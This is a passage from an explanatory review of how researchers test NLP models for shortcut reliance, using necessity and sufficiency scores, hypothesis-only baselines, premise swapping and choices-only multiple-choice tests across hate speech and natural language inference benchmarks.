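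The fillings were mostly inoffensive and varied, though they became less fluent as the number of gaps grew. Some replaced a group name with words that a person writing tests might not think of, as in "I hate surprises" and "This is a subreddit I hate."

### The condition that the estimate drops

By definition, sufficiency covers only texts that the classifier did not label hateful before "women" was added. The estimate doesn't check how the classifier labels texts without the word. It includes "women" in every text and counts every hateful label, including those the classifier would have given without it.

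The output of the classifier that flags "hate" doesn't depend on "women", yet the word gets the same score of 0.25 as it does for the careful classifier. Under the definition, the scores would differ. We would first replace "women" in "We hate women" with a word such as "surprises". The careful classifier would not flag "We hate surprises", so its change of label when we restored "women" would count. The classifier that flags "hate" would already have flagged "We hate surprises", so we would exclude the sentence and the score for "women" would fall to 0.

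So the estimate can overstate the sufficiency of a group name, especially for a classifier that is oversensitive to other words. Neutral fillings reduce the problem but can't remove it while some of the original hateful words remain. Checking the condition would require running the classifier on a second version of each sentence, with the group name replaced.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, do keep a condition of this kind, and they collect inputs that meet it before making the change. However, they work with images and graphs, and their version of sufficiency concerns changing a feature instead of keeping it, so their results don't show how much the scores for group names would move.

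### HateCheck

The test sentences come from *HateCheck* by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), who define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who work on online hate at non-profits, then wrote 29 tests with 3,728 short sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain similar sentences that are not hateful. Many sentences come from templates with a slot for the group, so the same sentence exists for women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped a template if fewer than four agreed with the intended label for any of its sentences.

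Balkır and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency on 120 explicitly hateful sentences, half about women and half about Muslims. They then looked at errors on two other kinds of sentence:

- neutral and positive mentions of the same groups, such as "I live with two Muslims" and "I love women" (tests F18 and F19, with 45 sentences per group)
- abuse of other targets, which are objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower"), individuals ("You make me sick") and unprotected groups such as artists (tests F22 to F24, with 192 sentences)

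They expected high sufficiency to correlate with errors on the neutral and positive mentions, and low necessity with errors on abuse of other targets.

They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, each known by its first author's name. Founta and Davidson contain tweets, and Vidgen contains Reddit posts. On each dataset, they trained one classifier to detect hate speech and another to detect abuse in general, which need not target a group.

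### Sufficiency and false alarms

The table shows the average sufficiency of each group name and the share of neutral and positive mentions that the classifier wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Sufficiency, "women" | Wrongly flagged, women | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | Wrongly flagged, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
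| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Five of the six classifiers flagged most harmless sentences about Muslims, and in all five the group name had a sufficiency of at least 0.74. Across the twelve combinations of classifier and group, the correlation between sufficiency and false alarms was about 0.95.

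The two Davidson classifiers provide the best evidence because they were trained on the same tweets with different labels. When the labels changed from hate to abuse, the sufficiency of "Muslims" fell from 0.74 to 0.41 and its false alarm rate fell from 78% to 22%. For "women", both figures rose. Sufficiency therefore reflected differences between the classifiers as well as between the two words.

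The score is less useful for ranking classifiers with similar false alarm rates. Sufficiency for "women" ranged from 0.21 to 0.34 across three classifiers with the same false alarm rate. Of the two Vidgen classifiers, the one with lower sufficiency for "women" had slightly more false alarms.

The six classifiers are also a small sample, and they are not independent, because all use the same architecture and each pair shares a dataset. Balkır and colleagues also trained each classifier only once. For Muslims, the correlation across the six classifiers drops from 0.97 to about 0.7 without the Davidson abuse classifier.

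The result is also less surprising because the two tests are similar. The sufficiency test puts "Muslims" into mostly neutral sentences written by a language model, and F18 puts it into neutral sentences written by people, so a classifier that fails one will probably fail the other. Their agreement is good evidence that the generated sentences are a fair substitute for handwritten ones, which would help in testing words that have no handwritten sentences. For group names, though, anyone with access to HateCheck can count the false alarms directly.

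Low sufficiency isn't necessarily a good sign either. When Röttger and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the Davidson data, it correctly labelled only 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. A classifier that barely reacts to "women" raises few false alarms but may also miss hatred of women. Balkır and colleagues calculated their scores only on hateful sentences that the classifier caught, so the sentences it missed don't affect the average.

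### Necessity and abuse of other targets

The evidence for necessity is weaker.

| Classifier | Necessity, "women" | Necessity, "Muslims" | Flagged, unprotected groups | Flagged, individuals | Flagged, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.89 | 19% | 15% | 5% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.65 | 45% | 72% | 37% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.91 | 37% | 18% | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.83 | 26% | 28% | 14% |
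| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.97 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.82 | 40% | 61% | 0% |

The classifiers with the highest and lowest necessity scores fit the prediction. The Vidgen hate classifier has the highest necessity and almost never flags abuse of other targets. The Founta abuse classifier has the lowest necessity overall and flags the most, including over a third of the complaints about things like cauliflower. But the other two abuse classifiers have nearly identical necessity scores, and one flags abuse of individuals more than twice as often as the other.

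Calling all of these errors is also odd, because a classifier trained to detect abuse of any kind is right to flag "You make me sick". For the abuse classifiers, only the complaints about objects are clear mistakes.

Balkır and colleagues also expected group names to be less necessary for detecting abuse than for detecting hate. This held in five of six comparisons. The exception was "women" in the Davidson data, where necessity was 0.58 for hate and 0.82 for abuse.

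They repeated the experiment with mask tokens in place of the generated words and report that the overall trends stayed the same. Necessity fell in all twelve cases, by as much as 0.35, but sufficiency never changed by more than 0.01. Such a small change is hard to believe, given how much the choice of replacement mattered in the comparisons by Hase and colleagues and by Bassan and colleagues. They may have reused the generated sentences by mistake when they recalculated sufficiency. Until someone checks, the rerun is weak evidence that the sufficiency scores don't depend on the replacement.

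### What a single importance score leaves out

Most explanation tools give each word one number. Balkır and colleagues compared their scores with those from two such tools, LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words by averaging each word's effect over many combinations. In one comparison, two classifiers had almost the same SHAP score for "Muslims":

| Classifier | SHAP | Sufficiency | Necessity | Harmless mentions flagged |
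|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 22% |

The word "Muslims" affects the predictions of both classifiers. It is usually enough for a positive prediction from the Founta classifier, but the Davidson classifier more often requires something else as well.

LIME missed a similar difference between the classifiers for "women". It gave the word a score of 0.011 for the Founta abuse classifier and 0.012 for the Vidgen hate classifier. The Founta classifier flagged 2% of harmless mentions of women and 37% of complaints about objects, while the Vidgen classifier flagged 36% and 0%, respectively.

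Scores for individual sentences can show how a group name interacts with the words around it. In "These women disgust me so much", the Founta hate classifier's prediction depended on both "women" (necessity 0.99) and "disgust" (0.96). When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20, and "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1.

The two scores work best in examples like these. Across all twelve combinations of classifier and group, SHAP still correlates with false alarms on harmless mentions at about 0.76, and LIME at about 0.62. Sufficiency does better, but a single importance score is still quite useful.

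Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested single scores on a larger scale, using 16 variants of explanation methods on models including Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. Within a single model, the best methods gave group words more importance in predictions that changed more when another group's name replaced the original. But when choosing the fairest of several models, some of them debiased, no method consistently did as well as swapping the names in a set of validation sentences. The researchers suggest that debiasing changes how importance scores behave. They didn't test sufficiency scores, but debiasing could affect those too.

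### Two labels and a neutral background

The method suits hate speech detection because one label, "not hateful", covers ordinary text. Other tasks have no such label. In film review classification, a filler trained on the negative label would surround "Spielberg" with criticism, which the name would have to outweigh to keep the prediction positive. That is harder than keeping a prediction of "hateful" amid ordinary text, so a sufficiency of 0.8 would mean something different in each task. In NLI, the filler could be trained on either of two other labels, and it would also have to write a hypothesis that fits the premise.

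The annotators of the four training sets also decided what counted as "neutral". If they labeled some hostile remarks about Muslims as neutral, the filler could have learned to write such remarks. The Founta and Vidgen classifiers trained on some of the same neutral posts as the filler, which may have made them less likely to flag its sentences. The Davidson classifiers don't have this overlap.

The estimate uses only the classifier's final label, so researchers can test a commercial model through its ordinary interface. However, it counts a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

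### Later uses

Two later studies test sufficiency without infilling. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, ask whether a whole concept is sufficient across a dataset, because they consider repeated changes to individual sentences impractical at scale. Their main example of a concept is describing a protected group in very negative words. HateCheck has hateful sentences that do this and others that object to it, such as "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting".

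The measure is 1 minus a classifier's average accuracy, across all possible decision thresholds, on an equal mix of the two kinds of sentence. A classifier that gives both kinds the same scores is right half the time at any threshold, so it gets 0.50. Of three public classifiers, one got exactly 0.50 and the other two got 0.40 and 0.41, so all three relied heavily on the negative words. However, a classifier that separates the two kinds perfectly, but only within a narrow range of probabilities, also gets a value near 0.50.

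A second measure does not require labelled test sentences. It finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the concept, then calculates how much the abuse score rises along that direction. Both measures ranked the same classifier as the worst, but agreement on one outlier among three classifiers is limited support.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, applied the necessity and sufficiency scores to five commercial language models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the models rated the risk of prompts that combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, then named the kinds of risk that had influenced them most. To measure sufficiency, the researchers deleted all but one of the risky passages and checked whether the rating stayed the same. The models named jailbreak attempts (efforts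 to bypass a model's safety rules) most often, but harmful requests had higher necessity and sufficiency. The task tests whether a model's explanation matches its behaviour. It does not test for shortcut reliance, because a risky passage should affect the rating.

### Newer classifiers

The false alarm rates from 2022 are weak evidence about current models. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four large language models, including versions of DeepSeek and GLM (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*). All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences) above 0.95. When only the group name differed between sentences, most of the gaps in false alarms disappeared. HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have done well partly because they saw its sentences in training.

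The remaining gap between groups came mostly from missed hate speech. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its explanation described the remark as personal or as not targeting a group, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

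Wang and Song found this by swapping names and did not calculate sufficiency. Balkır and colleagues' method would not have counted these failures, because it scores only the hateful sentences that a classifier correctly flags.

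## Swapping one half of a paired input

In many tasks, a model receives two texts and must judge how they relate, such as the premise and hypothesis in NLI or the question and options in a multiple-choice test. The phrase being tested can be one entire half of this input. If a model labels a pair a contradiction no matter what the premise is, the hypothesis is sufficient for that prediction, although it should not be.

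### Hypothesis-only baselines

A hypothesis-only baseline is a model trained and tested only on hypotheses, such as the classifier with which Gururangan and colleagues labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network this way on each of ten NLI datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. Results for five of the ten follow, with MNLI's figures from its development set and the others from test sets.

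| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Accuracy, hypothesis only | Accuracy, most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled in from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules that rewrite existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

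On SPR, the network beat the best published model that used both sentences, which scored 80.6%. Some of this success may be reasonable, because a reader who knows what judges do could guess that a hypothesis like "The judge was aware of the dismissing" is true. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge is arguably part of understanding language, and object mainly to quirks of the dataset.

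SNLI has other quirks besides the negation words. Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses tend to be long, probably because workers added details that the premise did not mention. Half of all hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. The instructions may also have had an effect. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment.

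Hypothesis-only models are still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one as the deliberately limited model in the product-of-experts method described earlier.

### Why a baseline says little about the full model

A strong hypothesis-only baseline shows that the hypotheses contain enough clues to predict many labels. It doesn't show that a model trained on both sentences uses those clues, because the baseline is a separate model trained only on hypotheses. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare this to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if they see only half of each example, but may learn the task properly if they see all of it.

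To test whether a model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis uses the premise, researchers took SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and get the new pair wrong.

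A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 91% of the ordinary test set, so it uses the premise much of the time. Accuracy depended on the kind of edit, ranging from 90% when a contradiction became an entailment to 42% when a neutral pair became one. The errors could come from relying on the hypothesis or from premises that were harder to interpret. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that a strong baseline is a warning sign that a full model might be ignoring the context.

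### The counterfactual attentiveness test

Editing premises by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replace the premise with a random one instead. Their counterfactual attentiveness test relies on a default label, which is the right answer when the two texts have nothing to do with each other. In NLI with three labels, the default is "neutral". The test has three steps:

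1. Run the model on the development set and keep only the examples for which it predicts something other than the default label.
2. Keep the hypothesis of each example and replace its premise with the premise of another example, chosen at random. Do this five times per example.
3. Count how often the prediction changes.

attentiveness = 100 × (swapped pairs on which the prediction changes) / (all swapped pairs)

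Suppose a model predicts that "The other men shuffled" entails "The other men were shuffled around". If the premise becomes "The dog barked" and the model still predicts entailment, the hypothesis alone was enough for that prediction. Subtracting the score from 100 therefore gives a sufficiency score for the hypothesis, with real sentences replacing the premise. The earlier test that placed "not" in other sentence pairs had to account for pairs that really were contradictions. The score here needs no such correction because almost none of the swapped pairs should keep their old label.

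The first step is necessary because a model that already predicts "neutral" should give the same answer after the swap. As a result, the test can't detect shortcuts that lead to "neutral", such as the suspected one for "soon". The test also counts any change as a success, including a change from entailment to contradiction, which is still wrong for unrelated sentences.

Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each of their ten datasets by hand. The swap changed the correct label in every pair checked from six of the datasets, including MNLI, and in at least 92% of those from the others. Because each sample had only 50 pairs, the swap could still fail to change the correct label in up to about 6% of all pairs from those six datasets.

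They dropped SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of its swapped pairs. SNLI pairs are usually labeled as if both sentences describe the same photo. In one swapped pair, the premise describes a man pointing at a chalkboard and the hypothesis describes a person with a big bag walking on tough terrain. Under SNLI's conventions, this is a contradiction. A model that kept predicting contradiction for such pairs would be right, but the test would mark it as inattentive.

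### MNLI stands out

The experiments covered NLI, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images. The table gives results for the NLI and paraphrase datasets, using up to 12 fine-tuned models on each. The second column shows the best accuracy of any model trained on only one of the two texts.

| Dataset | Best accuracy from one text | Most common label | Attentiveness of full models |
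|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 61.7% | 35.4% | 46.9 to 81.8 |
| WANLI (NLI) | 55.7% | 48.3% | 97.8 to 99.8 |
| RTE (NLI) | 63.2% | 52.7% | 97.0 to 100 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 78.8% | 63.2% | 97.1 to 99.9 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 58.6% | 55.8% | 78.7 to 100 |

Models trained on MNLI often kept their prediction when the premise changed. The lowest attentiveness score, 46.9, came from a model that had barely learned the task, but accurate models also scored poorly. DeBERTa-large was the most accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs, at 91.3%, but its attentiveness was only 68.6. In five of the six model families, the larger version was more accurate than the smaller one but less attentive.

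Results on QQP support Srikanth and Rudinger's point that a strong partial-input baseline is only a warning that a model may rely on one half of the input. One question from each pair predicts the label fairly well, yet the full models almost always responded to a swap. On PAWS, by contrast, one sentence alone is nearly useless for predicting the label, but RoBERTa-large still kept its prediction in about a fifth of swaps.

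Elazar and colleagues also cite reading comprehension, where models were attentive even though question-only baselines reached 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0. That comparison is weaker because the baselines also received an unrelated passage with the correct answer inserted, and an out-of-place answer may be easy to spot.

RoBERTa-base, the model that Srikanth and Rudinger used, had an attentiveness of 73.4 on MNLI. This is close to its 73% on their edited SNLI pairs, from which they concluded that it does use the premise. But a hand-edited premise can differ from the original in one detail, while a random one is usually about something else. Random swaps should be easy for a model that uses the premise, so 73.4 is a poor score.

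### More examples in the prompt

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that learn the task from a few solved examples in the prompt. With more examples, a version of GPT-3 became more accurate on MNLI but less attentive.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 92.9 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 66.0 |
| 6 | 76.3% | 62.5 |
| 9 | 77.4% | 62.0 |

Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI during training, which would help on the original pairs but not on new combinations. Memorisation doesn't easily explain the first row, since a model that had memorised the labels should have scored above 53.7% without examples. The set of tested pairs also changed. If GPT-3 without examples answered "neutral" whenever it was unsure, only its clearest cases would have entered the test. Elazar and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models on a shared set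 of NLI pairs, which lowered most MNLI scores by about four points, but they report no such check for GPT-3.

The decline wasn't universal either. Flan-T5-XL, a model trained on many tasks with instructions, stayed near 99 with and without examples.

### Training on swapped pairs

The same swaps can serve as training data. For each MNLI training pair with a label other than "neutral", Elazar and colleagues added a pair with a random premise and the label "neutral". After this training, the attentiveness of T5-large rose from 71.5 to 99.7, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

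Adding swapped pairs to GPT-3's prompt helped less. It raised attentiveness from 66.2 to 76.7 but lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%. A control prompt with extra neutral examples and no swaps raised attentiveness to 69.3 without lowering accuracy, so a small part of the gain may have come from the larger share of neutral labels.

T5-large was trained on data that matched the test exactly, so it only has to notice when two sentences are about different things to score 99.7. It could do that and still rely on the hypothesis whenever the premise is on topic, as it is in any real pair. Testing it on hand-edited premises would help to show whether it does, but Elazar and colleagues report only ordinary accuracy and attentiveness.

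The original low scores may also have a cause other than a shortcut. Workers wrote every MNLI hypothesis for its own premise, so a model trained on MNLI rarely sees two unrelated sentences and might treat them as contradictory. WANLI provides some evidence against this explanation, because it has the same three labels and its models scored close to 100. Its hypotheses also reveal much less about the label, which fits the view that MNLI models had learned a shortcut. Separate scores for entailment and contradiction would help distinguish the two explanations, because confusion about unrelated sentences is unlikely to lead a model to predict entailment.

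### Swapping compared with masking

Elazar and colleagues reject masking the premise because masked inputs are out of distribution. A swapped premise is an ordinary sentence, and the test needs only the predicted labels.

However, the pair as a whole may still be strange. A wrapper like Hsia and colleagues' could detect mismatched topics instead of masks, and training on swapped pairs may teach a model to do roughly the same. Choosing a premise on the same topic would make the pair more natural, but then we no longer know the correct label in advance, as the SNLI captions show. Editing the pairs by hand solves both problems but takes more work.

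Unlike masking, swapping also requires a task with a default label. It tests the hypothesis as a whole, without showing which words matter. A researcher could begin to isolate the effect of one word by comparing swapped pairs whose hypotheses contain "not" with those whose hypotheses don't. If the model keeps predicting contradiction after the swap much more often in the first group, "not" is a likely cause.

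A high score doesn't rule out other shortcuts. A model that relies on word overlap between the two sentences would do very well, because random pairs share few words.

### Multiple-choice answers without the question

Studies of large language models have adapted the partial-input baseline by hiding a multiple-choice question and asking the model to pick the right answer from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) found that four models beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 tests, by up to 33 percentage points, and found no evidence that memorisation alone explained the results.

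Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the school science questions from ARC, where random guessing gives about 25%.

These tests need no retraining, so the results describe the model itself. But the prompt stated that the question was missing and that the models could use any strategy. A good score therefore shows that a model can answer from the options alone, but not whether it does so when it has the question.

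The models also wrote out their reasoning, which gives some idea of how they chose. The researchers sorted 180 of these explanations from ARC by strategy. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, as when it picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns among the options or guessed what the question had been. Those guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly.

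Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat the model's written explanations as soft evidence because, although they passed several checks, they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. One case is more convincing because the researchers changed the item. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine as the only thing not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which became the correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

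### Is inferring the question a shortcut?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that working out the hidden question and answering it is a skill and shouldn't count as a flaw. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this view by counting an item as having a shortcut only if large models answer it from the options alone while inferring a question that doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this rule cut the share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Removing items with shortcuts from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

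The rule is probably too lenient, because a model might choose an option using a shallow cue and then generate a question to fit it. *BenchMarker* also found that 47% of TruthfulQA appears online, so models may have memorized some of the matching questions.

Other researchers see any success without the question as a problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that shortcuts are inherent in the multiple-choice format. It recommends hiding the options and letting models answer in their own words, a change that considerably altered the rankings of several models. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of hidden medical questions from their options, and treats this as a sign that the benchmarks have become less useful.

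The disagreement is partly about whether the benchmark or the model is being evaluated. If a model can solve a benchmark item without the question, the item is a poor test of whether the model can use the question, however intelligent the method. For evaluating the model, it matters whether that method would lead to wrong answers. Guessing the question from the options is harmless when no question is given. It becomes a shortcut if the model relies on its guess instead of the question it is given, because the same options could accompany a different question with a different answer.

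### Filtering out the easy items

An obvious fix is to remove the items that a model can answer without the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 38.3% of the time when shown only the four options. Ovcharov removed every item that Haiku answered correctly in at least five of eight random orderings of the options. Haiku's accuracy on the remaining 8,128 items was 20.4%, below chance. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right without the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3% right.

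Some apparent successes came only from a preference for particular answer options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it chose option A on 92% of items, and A was correct on 29% of them. That preference alone would have produced a score of 28.7%. GPT-5.6 had no such preference.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the high scores. When Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked Gemini to supply it, the model came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases. Without the question, it answered those items no better than the others.

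The more likely explanation is that strong models recognise real law. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of its options are to "perform minor everyday transactions" and to "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of the Civil Code. A model can choose it without seeing the question but needs legal knowledge to do so, which makes this cue very different from a "messy" number. On another legal benchmark, where the options referred to statements in the question (such as "i and iii"), accuracy without the question was at chance.

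Gururangan and colleagues had foreseen a related problem with filtering. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

### When the model has the question

None of these results shows how much a model relies on the options when it is also given the question. One way to test this is to swap the options between questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a control that pairs each question with the options of another, on which a model that uses the question should fall to chance. This control could be misleading for a large language model. If the question fits none of the options, the model might reasonably guess from the options alone, even if it would never do so with the right question.

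A fairer test uses questions that make sense but whose options, read alone, suggest a wrong answer. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, extracted 820 questions from existing commonsense datasets to expose models that rely too heavily on the options. They tested 12 models and found no such reliance when the models saw both the question and the options. This is the best evidence here that models that can answer without the question need not use the same shortcut when they have it. The study would be worth repeating with newer models that can answer half of a judges' examination from the options alone.

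## Negation, word overlap and punctuation in natural language inference

Guessing a question from its answer options is a fault only if it leads a model to the wrong answer, and the same is true of relying on single words. Whether a model should respond to "not" depends on how the word affects the correct label. Joshi and colleagues define this dependence precisely, then test how debiasing methods handle two kinds of feature in NLI: exclamation marks, which don't affect the correct label, and negation and word overlap, which affect it but don't determine it on their own.

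### Necessity and sufficiency for the true label

The definitions are close to those that Balkır and colleagues used for hate speech classifiers, but they concern the correct label instead of a model's output:

probability of necessity = P(the label would change if something else replaced the feature, given that the example has both the feature and the label)

probability of sufficiency = P(adding the feature would produce the label, given that the example has neither)

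Both are defined for a single example, with the rest of the text held fixed, and then averaged over many examples. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as

spuriousness = 1 − probability of sufficiency

To estimate necessity, they masked the feature, had RoBERTa-large fill the gap with something different, and labelled the new sentence pairs themselves.

| Feature | Label it tends to go with | Estimated necessity |
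|---|---|---|
| "!!" at the end of the hypothesis | Neutral | 0 |
| Negation word | Contradiction | 0.8 |
| High word overlap | Entailment | 0.7 |

They used only 20 examples, which is too few to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8 but enough to distinguish both from 0. The figure for overlap may look surprising. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The actor paid the guard", so only replacing "doctor" with a synonym would keep the label.

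Joshi and colleagues judge sufficiency to be low for both negation and overlap, but they did not estimate it. HANS supports their judgment for overlap, since half of its examples have complete overlap without entailment. For "not", sufficiency is probably closer to a half than to 0, though the word still often fails to produce a contradiction. Negating the hypothesis turns an entailment pair into a contradiction but leaves a neutral pair neutral. MNLI has about as many entailment pairs as neutral ones, so negation should turn about half of these pairs into contradictions.

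Taken strictly, the definition makes almost every feature somewhat spurious, because even "the movie is brilliant" can be sarcastic. Joshi and colleagues accept this and suggest treating a feature as genuine if its sufficiency is high.

### Why removing "not" is the wrong test

A word can predict a label whether or not it helps determine that label. "Titanic" may predict praise because famous films tend to get good reviews, although the title doesn't affect the sentiment. "Not" predicts contradiction partly because it changes what a sentence means. Crowd workers strengthened this correlation in NLI datasets by often negating the premise to write contradictions.

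A model should ignore words like "Spielberg" in the earlier example but respond to words like "not", so removing "not" is a poor way to look for a shortcut. The table extends an example from *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a 2022 talk by He, one of the researchers. The premise is "I love dogs", and an imaginary model predicts contradiction if the input contains "don't" and entailment otherwise.

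| Hypothesis | Correct label | Prediction from "don't" alone |
|---|---|---|
| I don't love dogs | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| I do love dogs | Entailment | Entailment |
| I don't love cats | Neutral | Contradiction |

Removing the negation changes both a careful reader's answer and the imaginary model's, so the first two rows can't distinguish them. The third row can, because it tests sufficiency by keeping "don't" and changing the context.

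Removing or adding the word can still reveal the opposite fault, ignoring negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with and without a negation. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. Still, these models don't overreact to negation in every setting, and a debiasing method that weakened their response to it further would make this fault worse.

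### New contexts bring new difficulties

The HANS results suggest that a model may fail in a new context because of the new words rather than the feature. Joshi and colleagues show how much this matters by testing the same models on two sets of high-overlap pairs, HANS and a set of pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. The table gives accuracy on each set.

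| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large seems to rely heavily on word overlap in HANS but hardly at all in MNLI. Joshi and colleagues say some of the gap may come from constructions that are common in HANS but rare in MNLI, such as passive sentences and words like "probably".

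The MNLI figure may make models look better than they are, though. Up to a fifth of the words in a high-overlap hypothesis can be absent from the premise, and one of them can be "not", so a model could label the hypothesis correctly by using the negation shortcut. A fairer set would have complete overlap and no negation, in constructions that are common in the training data.

The same difficulty affects any sufficiency score computed by changing the context. If a prediction stays the same in a new context, the phrase may have determined it, or the model may have processed the new words incorrectly.

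### Balancing the training data

Joshi and colleagues then ran three experiments on debiasing, the first of which was on data balancing. They trained RoBERTa-large only on balanced high-overlap pairs and tested it on low-overlap pairs, in which less than 20% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. They also did the reverse. For comparison, they added "!!" to some MNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones, then balanced the labels and repeated the experiment with pairs split by whether they had the "!!".

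Accuracy depended heavily on word overlap but barely on "!!". Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially those labelled entailment, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that someone who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold.

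This shows that equal accuracy across groups is the wrong goal for a feature like overlap. It's weaker evidence against balancing itself, because a developer would normally train on both groups. The comparison with "!!" was also an easy one, because the researchers added the marks to existing sentences, so the pairs with and without them were otherwise much alike. A natural irrelevant feature might not transfer as cleanly. Reviews of Spielberg's films, for example, differ from other reviews in more than the director's name.

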